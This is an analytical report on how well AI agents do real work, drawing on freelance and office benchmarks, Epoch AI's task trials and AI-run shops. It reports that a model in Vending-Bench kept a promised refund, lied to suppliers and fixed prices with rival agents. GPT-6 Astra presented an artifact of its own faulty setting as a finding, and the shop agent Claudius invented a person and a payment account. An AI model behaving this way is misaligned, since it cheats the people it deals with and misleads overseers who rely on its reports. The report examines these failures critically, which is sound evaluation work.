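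Human evaluators then compare the AI's ring with the freelancer's in a web viewer. Under the published procedure, each of three evaluators decides whether a reasonable client would reject the AI's version, accept it, or accept it and find it better than the freelancer's. They give written reasons, and the majority decides. They are told to forgive small flaws if the freelancer's version has similar ones. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models, but on closer examination the prongs, the small claws that hold the stone, were crude and rounded. The Center for AI Safety concluded that a client would not accept it as finished work. The automation rate gives no partial credit, so this ring scores the same as if the AI had submitted nothing.

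Mazeika and colleagues found poor quality in 45.6% of deliverables across about 400 evaluations at launch, missing or incomplete parts in 35.7%, corrupt or unusable files in 17.6%, and inconsistencies in 14.8%. A deliverable could have several of these problems. Some deliverables were empty folders. One agent produced eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes, and another drew a house whose appearance changed between views. Many agents could not check their own work when that required viewing a building from several angles or playing a game. The few successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and interactive charts.

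By July 2026 some failures had become harder to spot. In an architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture of a redesigned bathroom. The picture came from an image generator, and the 3D model it supposedly showed was malformed and had no surface textures. Only someone who opened the 3D file would notice. Hard-to-spot failures also matter for automatic grading. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it until it passed the same share of older models' projects as human evaluators had, 3.3%. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

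### From 2.5% to 41.3%

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | Up to $30 per project |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | Anthropic's Cowork software |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | Up to 24 hours and $150 per project, with a critic agent |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | Score published by Anthropic |

The scores down to Fable 5 appear on Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The index's makers do the human grading. Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, the date on Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Its score is in a table on Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, which refers readers to a separate technical document for details of the evaluation. The same table gives 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 17.9%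 for Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2's immediate predecessor.

The jump from 15.8% to 41.3% is too large to be luck, since with 240 projects the sampling error on the higher figure is about six percentage points either way. But agent software, time limits and budgets also changed, so the table doesn't isolate the improvement in the models. At launch the average attempt cost $2.34. By July the cap for Fable 5 was $150, or three-quarters of the price of the median project. The comparison least affected by these changes is probably between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, because Anthropic published both scores together. The rate more than doubled between those two models. The gap between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra is only one project.

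Fable 5's score is also sometimes given as 16.1%. According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, that figure covers only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls interrupted the evaluation. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 remaining projects, it would have scored 14.6%, still well ahead of any other model at the time.

The reliability of the grading deserves more attention now than it did at launch. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly every project fails. Two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of projects without looking at them would agree 94% of the time. The manual checks are better evidence. The researchers audited every project that evaluators had passed, and found no wrongly failed work in a random sample of 50. Those checks were feasible when the best agent had six successes,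 but Fable 5.2's score corresponds to 99, many of them presumably close calls. Mazeika and colleagues also expected agreement to fall as AI work improved.

The automation rate also gives a $50 logo the same weight as a $5,000 animation. At launch, Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but these were worth only $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%. If later models also succeed more often on cheap projects, 41.3% overstates the share of the freelancers' income that AI could replace.

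### APEX-Agents and Agents' Last Exam

APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, tests AI agents on the work of investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. According to Brand and Burnham, professionals devised its 480 tasks, then refined them with language models to make them harder. Professionals who completed a subsample took two hours per task on average. One task is to work out what shareholders would receive if a company converted to a real estate investment trust. Another is to decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under European law.

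The agent gets a folder that resembles a real office computer, with duplicate files, half-finished projects and documents about unrelated clients, so finding the right information is part of the task. The agent can't access the web. About 90% of the tasks ask for a written answer, which an AI checks against a list of required facts. This method seems reasonable for questions with definite answers, and less risky than asking an AI to judge a ring.

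In February 2026, when APEX-Agents was still new, Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score of 30%. Mercor also tested Fable 5 on APEX-Agents in June, but the 65.5% in its *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) is from APEX-SWE, a separate benchmark for software engineering, and isn't comparable with APEX-Agents scores.

Agents' Last Exam is a benchmark from a group led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, from Snorkel AI, which helped fund the benchmark, describes 122 public tasks in 55 sub-industries (not occupations). An agent might lay out a circuit board, find out why a payment system is failing, or calculate legal fees from a billing register. Snorkel AI calls the tasks long but doesn't give human completion times. Each task has its own computing environment and a hidden reference answer. A fixed program grades the work, so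 the score doesn't depend on human taste or an AI judge.

The best agent on version 1.1, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, fully completed 45.9% of the tasks. Opus 5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi 3.1 Pro followed with 43.4% each, and GPT-6 Astra with 42.6%. With partial credit, Gemini's average score was 77.4%. If completed tasks count as 100%, it averaged about 58% on the rest. Current agents often produce work that is mostly correct, which is awkward for an employer because somebody has to find out which part is wrong.

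Scores were about half as high at launch. The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%* ranks GPT-5.5 first and reports that most agents scored zero on the hardest of three groups of tasks. GPT-5.5's pass rate ranged from 21.1% to 24.0% across three kinds of agent software. The software that gave the best pass rate did not give the best average score.

The scores of 24.0% and 45.9% come from partly different sets of tasks, because the benchmark replaces some of its public tasks about every six months to limit leakage into training data. None of the top five models at launch is on the v1.1 leaderboard, so we can't compare one model's scores on both versions to tell whether the new tasks are easier or harder.

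### Why GDPval scores are so much higher

GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval at its highest effort setting and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index at a medium one. More effort might have raised the Index score a little, but Opus 4.5 scored only 3.75% on the Index even with a longer time limit and more software installed. The kind of output explains more of the gap. GDPval tasks are mostly research and writing that produce documents, spreadsheets and slides, while most Index projects require things that people look at or listen to. Models handle text much better than 3D geometry or video, and they can check a calculation far more easily than they can judge whether an animation looks professional.

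The Index also excludes some of the work that AI does best, namely content writing and related categories. Models could already complete many of those projects, so including them would have shown little about progress. This makes sense for a test meant to track improvement over several years, but it means that the launch score of 2.5% does not estimate how much freelance work AI could do. For example, a client could have used AI to write a blog post in 2025, but the benchmark would not have included that project.

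The Index's projects are longer, averaging 29 hours against seven for GDPval, but length alone does not explain the gap. The Center for AI Safety tested whether longer work is harder for AI and found that, within the Index, success rates were flat or rose slightly with the time a project had taken a person. Agents still could not do some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but they finished some digital art and coding in minutes that would have taken a person hours. Differences between fields could hide an effect of length within each field.

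GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also use different grading standards. GDPval graders choose the better of two documents, so an AI can win because the professional's work was unusually poor. Remote Labor Index evaluators judge whether a client would accept the whole delivery, and one truncated video or missing source file is enough for a rejection. The second standard is closer to the decision employers face. A company needs every part of an AI's invoice to be usable, even if the invoice looks no better than a clerk's.

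### Tasks that someone can grade

A benchmark can include only work that someone can grade, and critics think this makes AI look more capable than it is. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) give this as one reason why AI nears the maximum score on one benchmark after another while its economic effects grow more slowly. They add that developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on a benchmark. The two problems reinforce each other, because if a program can grade a task, developers can also train a model on thousands of similar tasks by rewarding right answers. This kind of training is harder for tasks such as calming an angry client or deciding which of five requests to ignore.

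This criticism applies to GDPval, because Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software, personal information or communication between people. Much of what the accounts clerk's task list missed is work of this kind, such as knowing the firm's unwritten procedures and getting a manager to approve a payment. A model could win every GDPval comparison without showing that it can do any of this work.

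The Remote Labor Index leaves out tutoring, project management and other work that requires talking to clients or working in a team, which probably helps AI. It also leaves out search engine optimisation, where a client has to wait for the results. But it excludes back-end software development too, because evaluators can't easily inspect it in a web viewer, and programming is among the things agents do best. These exclusions, together with the missing writing projects, make it hard to say whether the Index is easier or harder for AI than freelance work as a whole. APEX-Agents uses tasks deliberately made harder for models, and Brand and Burnham could not tell how far this made them unrepresentative of the actual jobs.

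Even within computer work, these benchmarks sample only a small part of what people do. GDPval covers 44 of the 831 occupations in the wage data it draws on, with 30 tasks for each. Those 44 are large occupations, whose workers earn a total of $3 trillion a year, but 30 tasks cannot represent everything that a lawyer or a nurse manager does at a desk. The Remote Labor Index includes 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Agents' Last Exam has 19 tasks each in business, computing and health, but only two in law. An employer whose work isn't sampled learns little from an average score across all the tasks.

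Another problem is that public tasks may end up in models' training data. The Remote Labor Index keeps 230 of its 240 projects private, and Agents' Last Exam holds some tasks back for its official scores, but all 480 APEX-Agents tasks are public. About 5% of GDPval tasks also assume a date that has since passed, which can make them easier. One asks for an outlook on the energy market for the first half of 2025. An agent with web access can now look up what happened, which the professional who set the standard could not do.

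### What a high score would show

People who build these benchmarks have a good reply to much of this criticism, which is that capability tests give an early warning. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that statistics on adoption and growth arrive late, since earlier technologies took years or decades to spread. A test doesn't have to resemble a whole job to give that warning, as long as models that score higher on it are also more useful at work. Brand and Burnham expect this to be true of all three benchmarks they reviewed. That is plausible, especially for the Remote Labor Index, where every success replaces work that had a price. But it is still an expectation, and none of the four benchmarks measures what happens to an employer's output or payroll when scores rise.

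Mazeika and colleagues go further and argue that an AI that could do all current remote work could probably learn new jobs as they appeared, because AI is general, unlike earlier machines. They add that the AI must not have overfitted, meaning that it learned the test instead of the work. If the criticism about training to benchmarks is right, a high score alone would not be enough to show this. Good results on unfamiliar work would be much better evidence.

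Brand and Burnham think that even near-perfect scores would not show that AI can automate whole professions, mainly because GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give the agent all the relevant information and little else. In an office, somebody first has to find out what the client wants, which files are current, and whether the request makes sense. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave models less context for GDPval tasks, they performed worse.

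The briefs in the Remote Labor Index are complete because each came from the freelancer who had finished the project, and reviewers asked about anything missing. The freelancer already knew what the client wanted, so the brief could state as plain instructions details that had taken perhaps a dozen messages to settle. The agent therefore benefits from clarifying work that a person has already done.

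Agents also get a single attempt, which both helps and hurts their scores. They don't have to deal with a client who changes the requirements halfway through, but they also don't get the feedback that any freelancer would. Fable 5 might have fixed the prongs on the ring if the client had pointed them out. A project that fails in the benchmark could therefore succeed in practice after one comment, but an employer would also have to pay for the time people spend giving such comments.

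All of the reviewed benchmarks also lack the wider business context. An employee who prepares a quote may know that this client pays late, or that the firm is about to raise its prices. The messy folders in APEX-Agents are meant to recreate some of this, but the agent still doesn't have to follow a company's general policies or strategy. It also starts afresh on every task, so the tests cannot measure the effect of experience, which makes a clerk more valuable in the third year than in the first month.

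The results in the review make agents look worse than they are. Brand and Burnham suspected that the agent software was holding models back. APEX-Agents gave models 79 special tools, many of which only wrapped ordinary programming libraries that the models already knew how to use. Early agents on the Remote Labor Index had an hour for projects that took people days, and they used Linux desktops, which cannot run some standard design programs. The Index team has since fixed much of this, and scores rose when it tested newer models with the better software. A low score, especially one that is a few months old, is therefore weaker evidence about what AI cannot do than it appears.

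The significance of a high score depends on who is buying the work. Freelance clients often want a single deliverable, and they don't care whether the supplier understands their company. If an agent could complete nearly all of the projects in the Index for less than the freelancers charge, clients could stop hiring freelancers for that kind of project, which would be labour substitution. At a score of 41.3%, the client still has to work out which deliveries are good, and the Center for AI Safety found that agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work.

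Brand and Burnham expect the effect on employees to be closer to what happened to programmers when coding agents became good. People would spend less time producing documents and more time deciding what to ask for, delegating it and checking the results. Employers might need fewer people, depending on demand, but agents would still be doing tasks within jobs that people hold. This seems to be the right reading of current scores. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. The six included Fable 5.2, which has the highest published score on the Remote Labor Index.

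## What happens when an AI agent is given a whole role?

A job differs from a set of work samples mainly in what happens between the tasks: finding out what the work is, keeping track of earlier promises, dealing with people who want something, and fixing what goes wrong. A few organisations have tested agents on this by giving them the duties of the organisation's own staff, or a small business to run for months. The agents did a surprising amount of the work, but people still had to step in, often because of mistakes that most work-sample benchmarks cannot detect.

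### One researcher's three tasks

In February 2026 Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, tried to get AI to do parts of his job (*How close is AI to taking my job?*, Epoch AI, 2026). He picked three tasks that Epoch AI's staff had done and that he expected to be difficult for AI. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, to reflect how he normally uses AI, and judged the output by whether he would use it.

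The first task was to rebuild the interactive web page for GATE, Epoch AI's economic model of automation, which has more than forty parameters. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had the paper, the original page and descriptions of the graphs. It quickly produced a working site, but many of the site's predictions were far from the official ones. Growth in world output, for example, was much lower. The site also lacked a mode for comparing settings. Ho judged it unusable, though a visitor who did not know the model's real results could easily have believed the graphs.

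For the second task, Claude Opus 4.5 had to write one of Ho's past newsletter articles, about how well people had forecast AI progress in 2025. It received the survey questions, the results and earlier articles to show the style, so it did not have to think of a topic. The first draft had no graphs, skipped some of the questions and explained the forecasters' errors with unsupported claims. Ho's colleagues usually comment on his drafts, so he gave Claude two rounds of feedback, with about forty comments in total. Claude added graphs and links, but new problems appeared, such as text in the wrong part of a graph. Ho decided he would rather rewrite the article from scratch.

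The third task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch AI's website and to Substack, a newsletter platform, which takes about two hours. Claude, working in a browser, failed to copy the whole text at once and then read the document one screenshot at a time. OpenAI's browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, moved the main text to Substack but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

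This last result is probably the most outdated. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat Slay the Spire, a strategy game they play by clicking on a screen, to winning over 90% of games at its basic difficulty.

Ho gave even odds that AI would manage all three tasks by early 2029, but he did not expect to lose his job then, because his work would shift to other tasks. For example, Epoch AI's staff write questions before podcast interviews. If Claude became better at that, the hard part would be asking good follow-up questions during the conversation. Ho suspects that work can keep shifting like this for a surprisingly long time, partly because people often don't know about a bottleneck until they run into it.

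### Eleven tasks marked like staff work

Epoch AI then expanded the exercise into a collection of tasks called the Epoch Automation Reports. In the October 2026 round, according to Mantell and Stewart, six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and roughly the context a new employee would get. It had one attempt and no human help.

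Hong and colleagues marked the results against the list of requirements they would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each averaging 65%. The models did best on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, struggled even with those tasks.

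Hong and colleagues say that every one of these outputs would have been rejected or sent back if a person had submitted it, so meeting 65% of the requirements was not enough. The requirements a model meets may also be the easy ones. For instance, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could carry out.

An average also doesn't show how often an agent meets every requirement in the same piece of work, which is what an employer needs. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and an agent meets each one 95% of the time, independently of the others. It would meet all 20 only 36% of the time, or 82% if it met each one 99% of the time. Real errors tend to cluster, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that an agent could have good averages for a long time while finishing very little, and then become usable quite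 suddenly.

One of the failures came in a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to evaluate other AI models. It set a token budget, which limits how much text a model can process or produce during a run, so low that 22% of the runs could not return any answer. A researcher who saw this would probably suspect the set-up, but GPT-6 Astra presented the failures as a key finding about what the models were capable of. Although the mistake in the settings was small and easy to fix, presenting it as a result would have misled anyone who read only the conclusions.

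The other failure was a matter of taste. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch AI's graphics and asked to make a new one, but its graph was so crowded with information that it communicated little. Epoch AI's designer, given the same task, made a clean, simple chart. A house style consists partly of what people leave out, which is hard to infer from examples. This is the same kind of knowledge as the accounts clerk's unwritten procedures, and Epoch AI may never have written it down either.

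Newer models have narrowed the gap, though unevenly. In the November round, Hong found that Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65% for usefulness at one office, even though the two models roughly tie on the index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Two Claude models also reached the standard of a contractor, though not of an employee, at analysing a data centre, and companies do pay for work at that level. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which suggests that agents may not check their own work reliably.

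Hong and colleagues have already removed the task of making a basic chart from the test, because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable one at the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing the task was sensible, but if Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that AI can do, the average score might stay near 65% for years while agents take over more of the office's work.

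### A simulated company with simulated colleagues

Epoch AI's models worked alone, but most office workers depend on colleagues for information. *TheAgentCompany*, a 2024 benchmark by Frank Xu, Yufan Song and colleagues, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, puts an agent inside a fictional software firm. The firm has a code repository, shared files, a project management system and a chat program. Language models play the other employees, and no human helps the agent. The agent gets 175 tasks from areas including software engineering, project management, personnel, administration and finance. Some are impossible without asking the right colleague. Graders award partial credit at checkpoints.

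The best agent at first, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 24% of the tasks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro later completed 30%, and scored 39% with partial credit. Both models are old, and current ones would probably do much better. The agents tested did worse at administration and finance than at software engineering, even though most people would find software engineering harder. A pop-up window that a person would close without thinking could block an agent completely.

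Others failed at simple social steps. In one case, a simulated colleague told the agent whom to introduce itself to next, but the agent treated the task as finished without contacting that person. Another agent couldn't find the colleague it needed on the chat program, so it gave a different user that colleague's name. This followed the wording of the instruction but didn't serve its purpose, because the renamed user didn't know the answer.

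The simulated employees are more patient than real ones, always available, and never resent questions from an AI. Each task also starts from a fresh copy of the company, so the benchmark can test whether an agent finds out what it needs to know, but not whether it would remember that information a month later.

### Running a shop

Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, built Vending-Bench to test much longer work. Anthropic says AI's economic usefulness depends on whether models can work for days or weeks without a person intervening, which the simulation is meant to measure. The agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine. It has to find suppliers by email, order stock, set prices, collect the cash and pay a $2 daily fee. Its score is the business's final value. A run can involve over 20 million tokens of text, far more than the models of the time could take in at once.

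In the original results, published by Andon Labs in February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs. A person who tried the simulation a single time finished with $844. But Claude's worst run ended with less money than it started with. Every model had runs that broke down, usually after a small error such as assuming that a delivery had already arrived. In one, Claude decided that the business had closed, saw that the daily fee was still being charged, and tried to report this to the FBI as a cybercrime. The breakdowns did not cluster around the point where the model's working memory filled up, so a full memory alone cannot explain them.

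Newer models earn a lot more. On the second version of the test, which simulates a year and again starts with $500, Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 ended with about $8,000 on average. It also behaved worse. It promised a customer a refund but kept the money, gave suppliers false information, and arranged prices with competing agents. An employer would expect a person in this job to make money without doing any of that, and the final balance doesn't show how the agent made the money.

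Simulated customers don't argue in person, though, so Anthropic and Andon Labs also opened real shops. Andon Labs has since opened bigger ones.

| Business | Model | What people did | Financial result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic office shop, phase one, 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Restocked the shop and played the wholesaler | Lost money |
| Anthropic office shops, phase two, 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, later 4.5 | Delivered and stocked goods, checked purchases, reversed bad decisions | Few loss-making weeks by the end |
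| Andon Market, San Francisco, 2026 | Claude models | Greeted customers, restocked shelves, reviewed a dismissal | Losing money in September |
| Café in Stockholm, 2026 | Google Gemini at launch | Prepared and served the food and drinks | No profit by November |

In the first phase of the office experiment, Project Vend, the shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack, the office messaging system. It could search the web, keep notes and send emails asking for physical help. Anthropic found that Claudius was good at finding unusual products, such as a Dutch brand of chocolate milk. But it sold items for less than they cost, and its steepest loss came after it bought a large number of metal cubes and priced them too low. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a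 Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run an office vending business.

The second phase went much better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes shops in San Francisco, New York and London, where weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared by the end. Anthropic had moved to newer models, but it had also added customer records, a display of what each item had cost, better web research and a way to collect payment before ordering. One of the most effective changes was to make Claudius follow a procedure and check prices and delivery times before it answered a request. It then quoted higher prices and longer waits, which were more realistic. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from human work to redesign the job around the agent's weaknesses.

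Adding an AI manager helped less. Anthropic installed a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to set targets and control discounts. Discounts fell by about 80%. But Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages for hours about "eternal transcendence". They ran on the same model and shared many blind spots, so one was a poor check on the other. A third agent with a separate role, making custom T-shirts and other merchandise, did better.

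Andon Market is an ordinary street shop in San Francisco. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the owners gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. It also made mistakes in the staff schedule and placed large, unnecessary orders, including one for candles, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders rightly thought unlikely. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a September report that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. This is almost certainly the San Francisco shop whose $62,000 loss Huxiu described.

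The Stockholm café opened in mid-April 2026 under an agent called Mona, with a budget of $21,000. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona set up electricity and internet, secured a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. Setting up a café is a long list of separate tasks, which suits an agent. Mona did less well at running the café day to day. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. By mid-May the café had taken $5,700 and spent more than $16,000, though some of that went on opening costs.

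Six months later the café had still not made a profit. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. This mostly reflects a lack of customers. If ten people spend $6 each, the café takes $60, and a human manager would cost far more than that per day. Early sales had been around $200 a day, so trade seems to have fallen since the opening.

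### Remembering what it decided

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Running a shop generates far more text than that within weeks. The agent therefore has to keep notes and, at the right moment, look up facts that a person would remember, such as that the storeroom is full of gloves.

Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, 6,000 napkins, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. According to Landymore, Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told the Associated Press that Mona has no memory of earlier orders once they drop out of the context window. This explains repeated orders better than it explains the tomatoes, which look more like a failure to connect the shopping list with a menu that was presumably available the whole time.

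In August 2026, Luna, an AI store manager, dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that somebody first had to remind Luna of the policy, which Luna had written. An employee might reasonably wonder which rules apply when the manager needs reminding of them. Human managers can forget policies too, but most would remember an employee who had been late ten times.

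Claudius also failed to stick to a correction. An employee pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when they were nearly all of its customers. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Testing whether an agent will still act on a correction a week after agreeing to it requires a trial that lasts longer than a week.

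More tools have helped with records, but a failure to learn from experience may be a deeper limitation. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes EBR-bench, a test in which models play the same complex board game repeatedly. As of July, there was little evidence that they improved with practice. If this holds for office work, an agent would do its job about as well in its hundredth week as in its first, except where it could draw on notes that it or its employer had written. That matters a lot for jobs that people learn slowly, such as the accounts clerk's.

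### People who haggle, mislead or interrupt

In work samples, nobody tries to cheat the agent, but Anthropic's employees started trying as soon as the shop opened. Claudius refused to supply dangerous items, but friendly pressure worked very well. Customers talked it into giving them discount codes, then into applying the discounts to prices it had already quoted, and sometimes into giving away goods, including a tungsten cube.

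In the second phase, employees tried more elaborate tricks. One engineer proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents responded enthusiastically and had started on the terms before another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. In another case, Claudius held a vote on a name for the new chief executive. An employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for one option. Claudius ended up announcing that an employee named Mihir was the actual chief executive, and people had to reverse the appointment.

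Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* run the same kind of shop in their newsroom. They persuaded the agent to give away its entire stock, which Il Sole 24 Ore says included a PlayStation 5. Anthropic suspects this happened because models are trained to be helpful, so they make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. A supplier could exploit the same tendency by sending an agent in the accounts department a polite message with new bank details.

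It is less clear how much newer models have improved here. Haggling became less of a problem in Project Vend's second phase, but Anthropic admits that this was partly because its staff had grown tired of asking for discounts. The lying in Vending-Bench suggests that developers can make agents tougher without making them more trustworthy, while running a shop well requires both rejecting tricks like the fake vote and paying refunds.

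Ordinary interruptions are a milder version of the same difficulty. A shop agent gets requests from many people while tracking stock and deliveries. Anthropic thinks the merchandise agent worked well partly because it took over one stream of requests, so Claudius could concentrate on food and drinks. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs organises its shops similarly, with a lead agent above others that handle purchasing, customer messages and logistics. Companies divide work between people for the same reason, so dividing it between agents isn't a sign of failure, but each division adds another point where information can get lost.

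Agents also have the opposite problem of doing too little when nobody contacts them. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, cites difficulty in acting without a direct prompt as a lesson of the dismissal. Benchmarks cannot detect this because every task starts with a request. In a job, much of the value comes from noticing problems without being asked, such as a shop having too many candles, and acting on them.

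### Recovering from mistakes

People often make mistakes at work, and employers mostly care whether they notice and fix them. The agents in these trials were much worse at this than at the original tasks. GPT-6 Astra reported an effect of its own faulty setting as a research finding. For a while, Claudius told customers to send money to an account it had made up. Neither agent detected its error, so more effort on the next step would only have built on it.

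On 31 March 2025 Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person existed. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another supplier and claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the family in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees explained that it could not wear clothes, it sent a series of messages to Anthropic's security team. It returned to normal only after inventing a meeting in which security told it that the episode was an April Fool's joke.

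Anthropic does not know what triggered this, and says that one case is no reason to expect an economy full of confused agents. The model involved is also now very old. But the episode shows how an error can grow during long work, because the agent's earlier messages become part of the evidence it uses later. The invented conversation with Sarah would have made Claudius fail one task in a benchmark, but in the shop it affected how Claudius dealt with its only supplier.

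Someone at Anthropic happened to be reading the messages and objected, which ended the onion contract, the false election and an offer to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. The agents readily accepted these corrections, which is useful, but the recovery depended on a person who knew more than the agent did.

### How much a few shops can prove

These trials are closer to real jobs than any benchmark, but they are much weaker as experiments, and there are very few of them. No human manager ran a similar café nearby with the same $21,000, so we can't tell how much of the loss Mona caused. Many new cafés lose money in their first year. A boutique that sells board games and books about AI might fail under any manager, although Luna did choose the products.

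The effects of the changes between trials are also hard to separate. Project Vend's second phase had better models, better tools, new instructions and customers who were less interested in causing trouble. Shopkeeping is also a slightly odd test of office work. It requires physical work, which the agents had to hire people to do, and running a business alone is harder than most jobs under a manager. Failing at it is weak evidence about whether an agent could be a purchasing assistant in a large company with good procedures.

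Everyone involved knew that AI was doing the work. At Epoch AI, Ho judged attempts to automate his own job, and graders who know that a model made a chart may look harder for faults or be too easily impressed. GDPval's comparisons hid who had made each file. Knowing that an AI was involved probably affected the shops' customers more than it affected graders. Some people visited because an AI was in charge, and others came to trick it. A normal office vending machine doesn't face months of attacks by AI researchers, but if companies put agents in charge of real budgets, professional fraudsters would have far stronger reasons to trick them than Anthropic's staff did.

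The organisations that run these trials have interests too. Anthropic was testing its own model in its own office, and Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes Andon Market as Anthropic-backed. Andon Labs benefits from attention to its shops and has announced that it is opening up its platform. Both have published plenty of embarrassing failures, so the reports don't read like advertising, but they may still favour odd episodes, such as those involving tungsten cubes, over routine work like pricing snacks correctly. A company that sells AI can also present each failure as something the next model will fix. Anthropic said after the first phase that most of the problems had clear solutions, and the results of the second phase partly supported this.

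For all of the shops, we lack the most useful figure for judging labour substitution, which is the number of hours people spent supporting the agents. An agent saves no labour if supporting it takes as much work as running the shop. Anthropic writes that even its improved agents needed a great deal of human support, some to move goods and some to get them out of trouble with customers, but it does not say how many hours this took.

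## How much human checking does AI work still need?

The time people spend briefing an AI and checking and fixing its work largely decides whether AI replaces workers or only helps them. Suppose an agent drafts a sales quote in five minutes. If an account manager needs three hours to check it, the employer still needs most of its account managers. If the check takes ten minutes, one account manager could handle a whole department's quotes. Someone who knows the job still has to check most professional work by current agents, and the check can cost far more than the AI.

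### Try the AI first, then redo what fails

Patwardhan and colleagues included a simple model of this in their paper on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of office tasks. An expert gives the task to an AI, reviews the result and, if it isn't good enough, does the whole task by hand. On average this takes

expected time = AI time + review time + (1 − success rate) × human time

Professionals needed 404 minutes on average to complete each of GDPval's public tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 was 90 times as fast, taking about 4.5 minutes, but experts took 109 minutes to review an AI's version.

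| Success rate | AI time plus review | Redoing failures | Total | Share of the time without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 113.5 minutes | 242 minutes | 356 minutes | 88% |
| 75% | 113.5 minutes | 101 minutes | 215 minutes | 53% |
| 95% | 113.5 minutes | 20 minutes | 134 minutes | 33% |
| 100% | 113.5 minutes | None | 114 minutes | 28% |

GPT-5's actual success rate was 39%, so it would have saved an expert only about a tenth of their time. If an AI succeeds less than 28% of the time, reviewing its work takes more time than using it saves. The older GPT-4o succeeded 12.5% of the time and would have made the work take 15% longer.

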